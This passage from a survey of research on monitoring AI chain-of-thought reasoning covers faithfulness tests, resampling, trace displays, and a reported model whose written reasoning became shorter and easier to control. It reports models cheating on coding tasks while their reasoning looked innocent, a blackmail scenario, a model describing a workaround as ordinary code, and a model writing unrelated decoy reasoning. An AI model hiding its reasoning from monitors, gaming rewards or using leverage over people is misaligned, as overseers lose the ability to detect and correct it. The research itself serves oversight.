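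The third experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and ordinary mathematics problems, with hints added only after training. CoT Gradient did not reduce accuracy. Both versions of the model followed wrong hints about equally often, but the one with ordinary training became less likely to mention them over time. With CoT Gradient, about 90 percent of the traces that followed a hint referred to it at least implicitly. The method therefore gives a monitor more evidence that the model followed a hint, but it doesn't stop the model from following hints.

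Yan and Hewitt instead tried to get the model to write down what leads to a high reward. After a first training run, they gave another language model some outputs with their rewards and asked it to describe what seemed to raise the reward. Of eight descriptions, they kept the one that most improved an untrained model's reward. They then trained again from the start with that description in half of the prompts, and taught the model to write the resulting reasoning even without the description. The judging model, for instance, began to write that it favored replies from Gemini.

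| Task | Wrong behavior, before → after | Monitoring score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% → 78% | 0.21 → 0.47 |
| Judging | 98% → 100% | 0.02 → 0.38 |
| Coding | 62% → 60% | 0.16 → 0.25 |

These are averages over the three models. The monitor now flagged 85 percent of the bad outputs instead of 18 percent. But it also raised more false alarms about models trained on the correct reward, particularly in the judging task. According to the description, which was correct, the reward in that task favored near-equal scores whatever the quality of the replies, and the monitor treated this as suspicious. The descriptions may be worth having even without the second round of training, because a developer could use them to discover that the reward is wrong.

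A more general approach comes from information theory. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, first asked how much a chain of thought can help a perfect monitor. Let *Y* be the property of interest, such as whether a program cheats, and let *I* be the information that the reasoning provides about *Y* beyond what the prompt already gives. The improvement in the monitor's accuracy is then at most

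√(2 · *I*)

If *I* is 0.02 nats, the reasoning can add at most 20 percentage points. Real monitors do worse because they may misread the reasoning or misjudge what counts as cheating.

Developers often don't know in advance which property will matter, so the researchers reward information about the output as a whole. Such information is necessary but not enough, because a trace that specifies only the variable names provides plenty of information about a program's text and none about whether the program cheats.

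*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a separate stage of training. The model writes several traces and outputs for the same prompt, and the program calculates the probability of each output after its own trace and after each of the others. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of three others, the average is 0.275 and the reward is the logarithm of 0.8 / 0.275, about 1.07, before an adjustment for length. If the output were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would have made no difference.

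Two further rules guard against side effects. The most informative traces in each group get no extra reward for improving further, which directs the training toward the weak ones. The training also penalizes the model if a given trace starts to lead to different outputs than it did originally. Otherwise, the model could raise its reward by giving ordinary sentences private meanings.

The researchers tested this on gpt-oss-120b after training it to shorten its reasoning. A language model rated the traces from 0 to 4 for completeness and legibility. On hard science questions, shortening had lowered the average from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56.3 percent of that loss and kept 80.2 percent of the savings in length. On AIME problems, which the model had not trained on, the new training recovered 23.6 percent of the loss.

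A harder case was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to cheat on programming tasks while its reasoning looked innocent to a monitor:

| Further training | Cheating that the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for informative reasoning, without the penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for informative reasoning, with the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gain, because the monitor caught only 3.9 percent of the cheating by a model that was rewarded for writing more and produced traces of about the same length. The version with the penalty also wrote the most correct programs, but the monitor still missed more than 60 percent of its cheating.

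## Four-in-a-row and step resampling: does the written deliberation drive the decision?

Even an informative chain of thought can contain passages that had no effect on the decision. To find out which passages affected it, researchers change the text, or let the model rewrite it, and see whether the answer changes. Board games suit this test because a written plan has the shape of a search tree, and anyone can check whether the chosen move follows from it.

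In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Sixing Chen and colleagues had language models play four-in-a-row on a grid of four rows and nine columns. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is less common online than chess, so models are less able to rely on memory. Full reasoning was available for 14 of the 27 models in the tournament, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and the analysis covers 9,696 traces from these 14.

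### From text to tree

GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree by listing every move the model had considered and placing each reply under the move it answered. For example, if a model described two possible replies to one move and then mentioned another move without following it up, the tree had two candidate moves, and only the first had replies.

To check these trees, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand. GPT-5 produced an identical tree for 75 percent of them, and the trees that differed typically did so by one move. GPT-5 found 158 moves at a depth of three or more and the person found 164, so the method wasn't systematically missing the deeper lines.

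Most of the trees were little more than lists of candidate first moves. The person found 800 of these candidates in the 140 traces but only 186 replies to them, so at least three-quarters of the candidates had no reply. The models' average maximum depth ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 moves, counting both players' moves. Earlier research estimated a depth of four to six moves for human players, but it inferred that depth from the moves people made, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

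Models with larger search trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B also won more at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. But once the researchers controlled for how many first moves a model considered, tree depth no longer helped predict its win rate.

### Two accounts of the same choice

The researchers then compared two accounts of how a model gets from its tree to a move. Both use a scoring function, *h*(*s*), which rates a position by how close the pieces are to the center and by patterns such as three in a row. The *full-tree* account carries these scores back up by minimax:

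- *V*(*s*) = *h*(*s*) if the trace goes no further
- *V*(*s*) = the highest *V* among the next positions if the model moves next
- *V*(*s*) = the lowest *V* among the next positions if the opponent moves next

The *myopic* account values each candidate move using only the position right after it, not the positions below that one in the tree. In both accounts, the probability of a move is proportional to e^*V*.

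Suppose a trace mentions moves A and B, and one reply to A. Move A makes three in a row, but the reply blocks it and creates a threat. With invented scores, the accounts disagree:

| Node | *h* | Full-tree value | Myopic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Reply to A | 1 | 1 | ignored |
| Move B | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The full-tree account gives B a probability of 88 percent, and the myopic account gives A the same 88 percent.

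The myopic account fitted the actual moves better than the full-tree account for all 13 models with enough data. When the two accounts disagreed, the myopic one was right on 1,236 turns and the full-tree one on 512. A third account blended the two, with a weight γ between 0 (myopic) and 1 (full tree). In the example, this blended account would switch from A to B when γ passed 0.5. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model.

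With a more general scoring function, γ was still zero for ten models, but it was between 0.21 and 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and for GPT-OSS-120B at both settings. So we can't say that every model completely ignores its deeper lines.

The comparison may also be unfair to the full-tree account. In the example, the trace includes a reply to A but none to B, so A loses value and B does not. If a model looks furthest ahead along the move it already prefers, the full-tree account will underrate that move.

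### Deleting parts of the deliberation

A deletion experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't need a scoring function. Claude Opus 4.7 labeled each paragraph of three models' reasoning traces by candidate move and depth of lookahead. The researchers then cut some of the paragraphs and had the model give its move without further reasoning.

Cutting only the concluding paragraphs changed at most 2.1 percent of moves. The researchers also cut a branch, meaning everything about one candidate move, and then put parts of it back. Each cell in the table gives the share of moves that changed in the three models.

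| Text removed besides the conclusion | Branch of the chosen move | Largest branch of a rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| The whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The branch, except paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, with paragraphs about the opponent's replies also restored | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

So the written reasoning affects the move, mostly through its shallowest part. Other things influence the move too, since the models kept it in 40 to 68 percent of cases even after the whole branch was removed.

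However, a paragraph that mentions only the first move can still contain the result of a deeper analysis. After working through six moves, a model might write that its first candidate "looks strongest", and the experiment would restore that sentence as shallow text. The deletions therefore show that a model can pick its move without its deep lines, but those lines may still have influenced the verdicts it had already written. The better fit of the myopic account is evidence that they had little influence.

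Sixing Chen and colleagues note that they studied only one game, and suggest that ignoring deep lines may be sensible. A model that imagines a long sequence may lose track of the board, which would make the last position a poor basis for a decision. If each imagined move had a 10 percent chance of introducing an error, a line of four moves would be right only 66 percent of the time. Language models may also ignore deep lines because they are bad at carrying values back through a long text, or because they have learned to look for immediate threats instead. Unused deliberation also does the models little harm, so there is little pressure to stop writing it.

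An overseer therefore can't assume that a consequence mentioned in a trace affected the decision. The vaccine dispatch model could write that a closed mountain pass would strand the van overnight and still choose as if it had considered only the travel time.

### The moves a model never mentions

The researchers also measured how much the list of candidates helps predict a model's move. They compared the myopic account with one that scored every legal move, whether or not the trace mentioned it. Knowing the candidates improved the prediction a lot for models that considered few moves, but only a little for models that considered many.

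If 30 squares are empty and a model writes about only two of them, it has ruled out the other 28 before its written comparison begins. An overseer can read why it preferred one of the two but has no score or reason for the other 28. For such a model, choosing which moves to compare is a value judgment, and probably the most important one in the decision. KataGo also rules out moves early, but an auditor can at least print its prior for every legal move.

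An auditor could ask the model about a move it left out, or score the missing moves with another program. But asking produces new reasoning and doesn't reveal why the original omitted the move. A model that comments on 20 moves records more of the decision, even if each comment is brief.

### Measuring a step by resampling

When researchers delete paragraphs, they give the model a text that it would not have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) reports that handwritten sentences, or sentences taken from another model or context, change the outcome less than sentences the model generates itself at that point. A model tends to ignore or overwrite the inserted text. The four-in-a-row models had no room to write a correction, but they could still have treated a trace with gaps differently from one of their own.

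*Resampling* avoids such edits. Like the automatic labels in *Math-Shepherd*, it relies on continuing the reasoning many times from a given step, but researchers count how often each answer comes up, not just the correct one. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use these counts to define how important a step is:

importance = P(original final answer, given the text through this step) − P(original final answer, given only the text before it)

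This is the advantage function from process supervision, except that it uses the probability of reaching the same answer as before instead of the right answer. Du and colleagues estimated each probability from 50 continuations. They called a step *consequential* if they were at least 95 percent confident that it had changed the probability by more than ten percentage points.

In one geometry problem, a model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and decided to check again. This had no effect on the probability of its final answer. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and the probability rose from about 52 to 94 percent. This second check led it to find a sign error. Both sentences sound like routine self-checking, although the second names a specific place to look.

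Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2 percent of the steps that the small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote with its long reasoning mode off. Turning that mode on made the model more accurate, but mostly because it was more often likely to succeed before writing its first step. The share of answers that were likely to be correct throughout rose from 24 to 61 percent. A long trace may therefore record a solution that the model was almost certain to reach from the start.

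A step can have zero importance and still be necessary for the answer. If a model works out the same subtotal in every continuation, the subtotal doesn't change the probability of the answer, even though the answer depends on it. Deleting the step can reveal this dependence, while resampling shows where the outcome was still undecided.

Macar and colleagues found that a hint in the prompt can shift the reasoning gradually, with no single step standing out. In a scenario where a model resorts to blackmail, they found that sentences about self-preservation had the least influence on what it did, while sentences about planning and finding leverage had more. Someone who read only the text might well have taken self-preservation to be the motive.

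### Finding the important steps by reading

Resampling takes a lot of compute, since 50 continuations from each of 100 steps means 5,000 continuations for a single answer. It would take much less if a reader could spot the important steps. Du and colleagues tested whether language models could do this. Some models received only instructions, while others, called *critics*, were first trained on examples whose importance had been measured.

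The untrained readers did poorly. On a standard ranking measure, even the best scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the measurement noise. The critics did much better, but mainly on wrong answers. The table shows how many of the steps the critics ranked in the top 0.5 percent were consequential.

| | Incorrect final answers | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained critics | 55–60% | 8–16% |
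| Limit set by measurement noise | about 61% | 72% |

Part of this gap may arise because the consequential step in a wrong answer is often the one that states the final answer, which is easier to recognize than the step where the model discovers how to solve the problem, more often the consequential one in a correct answer. The test used only reasoning from small Qwen models working on mathematics, so the figures may not apply to larger models or other subjects.

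People also find it hard to see how the steps depend on one another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed single sentences from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B and recorded whether a later sentence changed. They then asked 80 people with university degrees to choose, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal had changed it. Participants were right 29 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing. On questions where at least half of them agreed on an answer, that answer was right only 40 percent of the time.

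In one question, a model works out how far James runs and writes that each sprint is 60 meters. That statement changed when the researchers removed the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though most readers would expect it to depend on the sentence that gives the distance.

Without that sentence, the model began to write what it should find first, but it might still have reached the same total. Levy and colleagues measured what changes the next piece of text, which isn't necessarily what changes the decision. Scores were 38 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 21 percent for Qwen3-32B.

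### When internal evidence and monitoring disagree

A reader who can't tell which steps mattered may still catch a bad result. Li and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from monitorability based on two case studies, in which they examined both monitors and model internals.

In the first, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a direction in its activations associated with identifying a flaw and neutralized it. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they neutralized random directions. It also removed the mention of a flaw from 13 of the 27 analyses that had identified one. This is modest evidence that the written step reflects something the model uses, though the effect on verdicts narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

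Three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. They could read the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. Their majority verdict matched the human label in 42 percent of cases, whereas labeling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53 percent. The researchers repeated the test with analyses from two larger models. Of the 34 incorrect analyses written by the three models under test, the judges recognized only 4.

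One of those analyses claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. The explanation was coherent but wrong, because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. The jury accepted it unanimously, but a human expert with the same information rejected it. Making the reasoning more faithful would not have fixed the problem, because the jury already had the information it needed.

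In the second study, the prompt included a claim that an expert favored a wrong answer. A monitor correctly identified whether the model had given in to the claim in all 22 test cases. A rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success doesn't show whether the reasoning was useful. The expert was mentioned in 73 percent of the traces, but seven attempts to find a specific part of the network that controlled the effect all failed, so it is unclear whether those mentions reflect how the claim influenced the model.

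Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight should list the links it depends on and say which ones they tested. In their second study, they only assume the link from the reasoning to the answer, because they never edited the reasoning. The four-in-a-row deletions test that link.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that a chain of thought doesn't explain a model's decision, at least without further checks. They set three conditions for faithful reasoning: each step must be sound, the conclusion must depend on the steps, and the text must disclose everything relevant that influenced the conclusion. By their estimate, 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret a model. The share was higher among papers on autonomous systems (17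 of 27) and medicine (16 of 42).

They support this with several kinds of failure besides unmentioned hints. A model may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then use the correct value, 13, without noting the correction. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly through something like a lookup table, but when asked, it describes the carrying method taught in school.

Barez and colleagues suspect that the design of transformers is part of the cause. A transformer runs many computations in parallel, but text can present only one line of reasoning at a time. Several of these computations may lead to the same result, so a model can still give 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". This also makes deletion experiments harder to interpret, because when the answer stays the same, the deleted text may have been irrelevant or another computation may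 have produced the answer instead.

Barez and colleagues accept that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. A model might reach a diagnosis by matching similar cases and then justify it with textbook medicine, and a doctor can check that justification however the model reached the diagnosis. But they warn that such explanations can hide biases and encourage too much trust. In response to the claim that better models will close the gap between explanation and actual reasoning, they say that larger models may simply produce more plausible explanations, and that some tests found larger models less faithful.

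By contrast, Li and colleagues summarize Emmons and colleagues as arguing that the text doesn't have to be a complete account to help catch bad behavior in a running system, as long as a monitor can detect that behavior. They also report that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. So if a harmful plan is too complicated for a model to carry out without writing it down, at least some of the plan should appear in the text.

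Both sides can be right because they have different uses in mind. A patient who was refused treatment is owed the actual reasons, including any the text omits, while a monitor needs only one reliable warning sign.

### Redrawing the text for human readers

People struggle with long traces, so several groups have tried displaying them differently. The largest of these comparisons, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), tested 125 students. Each saw ten solutions to grade-school math problems in one of four formats. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, and students had to find the wrong step.

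| Display | Judged the solution correctly | Found the wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The last column is the better measure, because a student who rejected every solution would have scored 90 percent in the other column. The graph showed quantities as nodes, linked by the operations between them. It had the highest scores, but it wasn't significantly better than the other interactive displays for judging solutions. All three also had color coding and a summary of the problem, which may explain much of the improvement over plain text. Zhou and colleagues print an identical test result for three different measures, which is almost certainly a mistake, so the statistics need some caution.

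These were short, tidy solutions. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) used real DeepSeek-R1 traces, which Gemini 2.5 Pro divided into phases such as exploring and checking. They compared the raw text with a timeline and nested boxes. They also built a diagram of linked nodes, but dropped it after a pilot with four experts because it offered no advantage in dense traces.

The 18 participants described the model's strategy somewhat better with the new displays, and the nested boxes significantly reduced the effort they reported. But they were no better at judging whether the answer was correct. Seventeen judged correctly with the raw text, 17 with the boxes and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy, so there was hardly any room to improve.

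*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a tree against text. Its program, Hippo, uses GPT-4o to rearrange a DeepSeek-R1 trace into an editable tree of topics and subtopics. Sixteen people used both Hippo and an editable text version to think through everyday dilemmas, such as whether to step in when aging parents mismanage their money.

On a seven-point scale, participants rated their ability to make sense of the reasoning at 6.44 with the tree and 5.19 with the text. They also gave higher ratings with the tree for their awareness of the reasoning's assumptions (6.25 versus 4.69) and their confidence in their own decision (6.06 versus 5.06). These are self-ratings, and the dilemmas had no right answers to check them against. Hippo also stopped to ask users questions, so the tree layout may not account for the whole difference. The higher confidence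 could be a problem if the tree makes the reasoning look more orderly than it was.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool aimed more directly at errors. It runs an automatic error check on a trace and displays the trace with arcs and linked nodes. Its developers interviewed 16 users and worked through two case studies.

The three comparisons tested whether people could follow the reasoning or judge its correctness, but not whether they could tell which parts had driven the decision. A better layout won't reveal that on its own. An accurate tree of a four-in-a-row trace would give space to deep lines that barely affected the move and leave out every candidate the model never mentioned. A display could address the first problem by marking each step with its importance, measured by resampling. Macar and colleagues' open-source interface, which can draw a chain of thought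 as a graph, could be a starting point.

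## GPT-6 Astra: when less of the reasoning is written down

Resampling, deletion and better displays all require written reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its chains of thought are shorter and less informative to a monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many AI safety researchers had hoped that this would not happen soon, because they had an argument that capable models would have to keep writing down their reasoning.

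### Why hard tasks leave a written trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes that argument and calls readable reasoning a fragile opportunity for safety. Its authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The paper gives two reasons why a model might write down what a monitor needs to see. The model may have a habit of thinking out loud (*propensity*), which could fade, or it may be unable to do the task any other way (*necessity*).

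The design of transformers makes it necessary for them to write down intermediate results on long tasks. For each token, information moves up through the network's layers, and what a late layer computes can get back to an early one only through the tokens the model writes. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can take before it has to write something. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer can do one step, and a task takes 1,000 steps in sequence. The model needs at least ten passes, so it must use its text as memory to hand on intermediate results at least nine times.

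Korbak and colleagues argue that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that by default people can understand what it writes. The first claim follows from the transformer's design, but the second is an observation about current models, which learned to write from human text and mostly still write that way. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues added evidence that chains of thought are more informative when the task requires them.

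The argument has gaps, and Korbak and colleagues name several. It guarantees that some of the reasoning is written down, but not that the incriminating part is. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with a revolutionary who can still use a notebook for train times and the price of eggs, even though the secret police will read it. It is also unclear whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. And the threshold for "sufficiently difficult" rises as models improve, because a model that can do more in one pass needs its notes for fewer tasks.

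Korbak and colleagues warned about the kinds of training pressure seen in the DeepSeek-R1 experiments, and also about new architectures that would let a model reason at length in its activations. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI did publish its results. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra does a task and a second model answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint changed its answer or whether it cheated in its code. *Monitoring Monitorability* defines the score for these tests, which Xiong and colleagues also used in their training experiments.

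| What the monitor can read | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the drop in the first row comes from short traces. Astra more often writes little or nothing, and in several tests the gap mostly closes when OpenAI compares longer traces of equal length. The drop therefore looks more like a change in how much Astra writes than in how honestly it writes.

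But two of the tests still showed a gap at longer lengths. In one, on health questions with a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of it. In the other, on impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code organization, while Sol was more open about bypassing a constraint. Yet Astra's final answers in the patient test acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so an overseer could sometimes learn more from the answer than from the reasoning before it.

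AISI also tested Astra and found its reasoning generally understandable but more compressed than Sol's, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. The summaries users receive instead of the raw text were also unreliable, with up to 80 percent missing in long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

Anwar and colleagues distinguish three problems: a trace can lack the relevant information, it can contain the information in a form readers can't follow, or a monitor can misjudge clear text. Astra has mostly the first problem and some of the second. Anwar and colleagues consider the first the most serious because a better monitor can't recover information that isn't in the trace. They don't know how well the gains from their training method would last as models get better at reasoning without text.

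OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model better aligned than Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of OpenAI's evidence for better alignment comes from reading the chain of thought. The objection is fair because a monitor that reads the chain of thought has less to flag when the model writes less.

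### Measuring what a model can do without writing

Researchers test how much a model can work out silently by making it answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning. Its *no-CoT time horizon* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) is how long people need for tasks that the model gets right half the time under this condition.

Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covered 14 models on 43 sets of tasks. It found a horizon of about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and that horizons have doubled roughly every year since 2019. In AISI's September tests, reported in the system card, the horizon was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra.

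AISI returned to the subject in December with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which says that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the figures. Without writing any steps, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models tested before it.

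The estimates agree on a large jump, but the number of minutes is much less certain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 sets of tasks from the Redwood study. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of them, which left too few hard problems to locate the point where it starts to fail. On the 31 sets with short answers, the ordinary calculation gave 150 minutes. The estimate fell to 18.7 minutes when the researchers added ten imaginary sets of problems, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. Leaving out the sets that Astra had nearly mastered gave 9.2 minutes. The researchers' guess is 15 to 40 minutes. A commenter replied that the assumed failures had little justification and that Astra might not have a well-defined horizon.

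The curve behind the 18.7 minutes is roughly

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / 18.7)^0.554)

where *t* is the human time in minutes. It is very flat. Success falls to 80 percent at a minute and a half, but is still 22 percent at three hours. An overseer who hears "19 minutes" could easily imagine a model that reliably does 15-minute tasks in its head and never does hour-long ones, and both halves of that picture would be wrong.

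The average also hides large differences between kinds of task. These are the shares of problems solved without written reasoning:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual patterns) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

None of these tasks requires a model to plan a deception, which is what a monitor would most want to find in a trace. The human times are often guesses. Greenblatt, for example, asked Claude Opus 4.5 how long a typical participant in the AIME mathematics competition would need. AISI warned in September that its figure for Astra might be too high because the model could have seen similar problems in training. The horizon is therefore a proxy for how much a model could plan without writing it down. Redwood Research proposes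 that companies track it as a lower bound, since a model may be capable of more than a test shows.

Adding filler to the prompt, in the form of the numbers from 1 to 500, raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by about 12 points. The numbers contained no information about the problem, so the gain presumably came from the extra computation, as it may have in the board-game model's written searches.

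### Measuring control over the text

A model that needs to write out its reasoning may still be able to choose what it writes. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) reports reassuring results on this. Its test, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain words. The score is the share of reasoning traces that comply. The 13 models tested scored between 0.1 and 15.4 percent. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

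Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced it. In one small open model, the score fell more than tenfold during training. It seemed that training models to reason well might also keep their reasoning candid.

Astra broke that pattern by following the instruction in 60.9 percent of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Its control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. In AISI's September test, Astra complied in 93 percent of samples and Sol in 48 percent, although control still dropped sharply over long stretches of reasoning.

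In one example, the models were asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 and Sol discussed the instruction and the question anyway. Astra wrote a legible trace about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, which had nothing to do with the answer, and then answered correctly.

That demonstration doesn't show that Astra does this of its own accord. The test measures whether a model can follow an open request about its text, and OpenAI says that the ideal test would involve a model that has bad goals of its own and wants to hide them. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes the link between more control and less monitorability as an open question. It cites an experiment in which models' control over how sentences begin predicted whether they would obscure their reasoning after training on documents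 about monitoring, while control over upper and lower case did not. If that holds more widely, an overall score mixes informative tests with uninformative ones. The paper also cites work in which a little extra training or a better prompt raised the scores, so a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability.

### The dispute over the cause

Just before the release, the news site The Information reported that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, also known as a looped transformer, in which the model runs the same text through some of its layers more than once. The model can then take more steps before it writes the next token, which weakens the argument from necessity. In the example with 100 layers and 1,000 steps, using every layer twice would cut the minimum number of written handovers from nine to four.

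Ryan Greenblatt, who had measured the earlier time horizons, wrote that this might be the "single worst development" for AI safety so far. From the details, he thought Astra probably still relied on its written reasoning, though less than before. He worried most that a developer would next add loops until almost none of the reasoning was written down. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research shared this worry.

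OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that monitoring was getting harder, but for reasons that don't depend on the architecture, such as better pretraining, which makes models smarter without any written reasoning, and models' growing skill at manipulating their own reasoning. Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 paper, now works at OpenAI. He also attributes the drop to a jump in intelligence and says he is deeply worried by it. In the system card, OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and that models' control over that text has risen along with their ability to do without it.

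Pachocki's reply calmed some of the critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, called the clarification great news. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides had written the 2025 paper together. They still agree that a model reasoning entirely in its activations would be a disaster for oversight, but disagree about how much of Astra's decline came from a step in that direction and how far to trust OpenAI not to take another.

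*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that Astra has little recurrent depth but doubts that capability explains the rest of its improvement. The earlier trend implied a no-CoT time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, but Astra's is 30. The Redwood team also expected slower progress. Its median prediction, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. Astra also improved most clearly on tasks with many dependent steps, as one would expect from a deeper computation.

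But better training could also produce that pattern by teaching the model to do more in each layer. Doubling the depth also doesn't obviously explain a horizon more than eight times as long as Sol's, although the horizon is measured in minutes of human time and depth in network steps. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) treats capability and looping as candidate explanations and describes the effect of looping as largely unexplored. Only OpenAI can compare versions of Astra with and without the loops, so outsiders can't settle the question.

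If the loops are to blame, developers can agree not to use them. If OpenAI is right and the decline comes with capability itself, they have nothing simple to give up, and the post calls this the worst case. Pachocki told reporters that monitoring would keep getting harder (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). OpenAI says it will not accept further decline beyond a limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it doesn't say where the limit is. It is looking into monitors that read activations instead of text.

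### Would an explicit search escape the trend?

A search program's code determines how much it logs. If someone put a stronger network into KataGo, the full log would be as complete as before. In that sense, explicit search avoids the problem seen in Astra's traces, where less of the reasoning is written down.

The log would probably become less informative with a stronger model, because the model would do more of the work inside each node. This is an inference, since the measurements of Astra cover free-form text and not search programs. If Astra proposed and scored the steps in Tree of Thoughts, it might work out the whole solution for the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 before proposing 13 − 9. Its label of "sure" would then summarize a calculation that the log doesn't contain. The search would expand a few nodes and confirm the first idea, and the log would record every search step but very little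 of the reasoning.

Something like this already happens in board games. In KataGo's sample log, nearly all of the search's visits went to the move the policy rated highest. Leela's network can look ahead within a single pass. Astra's 78 percent on chess puzzles suggests general language models are moving in the same direction.

An overseer could watch for this by counting how often the search changes the policy's first choice. If that happened on 30 of 100 trips from the vaccine depot last year and on 2 of 100 this year, most of the deciding has moved into the network, even though every entry in the log is still correct. A chain of thought has no equally simple count, because nobody has a list of the options the model started with.

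The designers of a search program can also get more of the reasoning written down. They can make the steps smaller, require a minimum number of visits for every option, or use a weaker model for the proposals and scores, so that less can happen in one pass. These changes take more computing power and may reduce quality, and a developer whose search almost never changes the answer will be tempted to switch it off.
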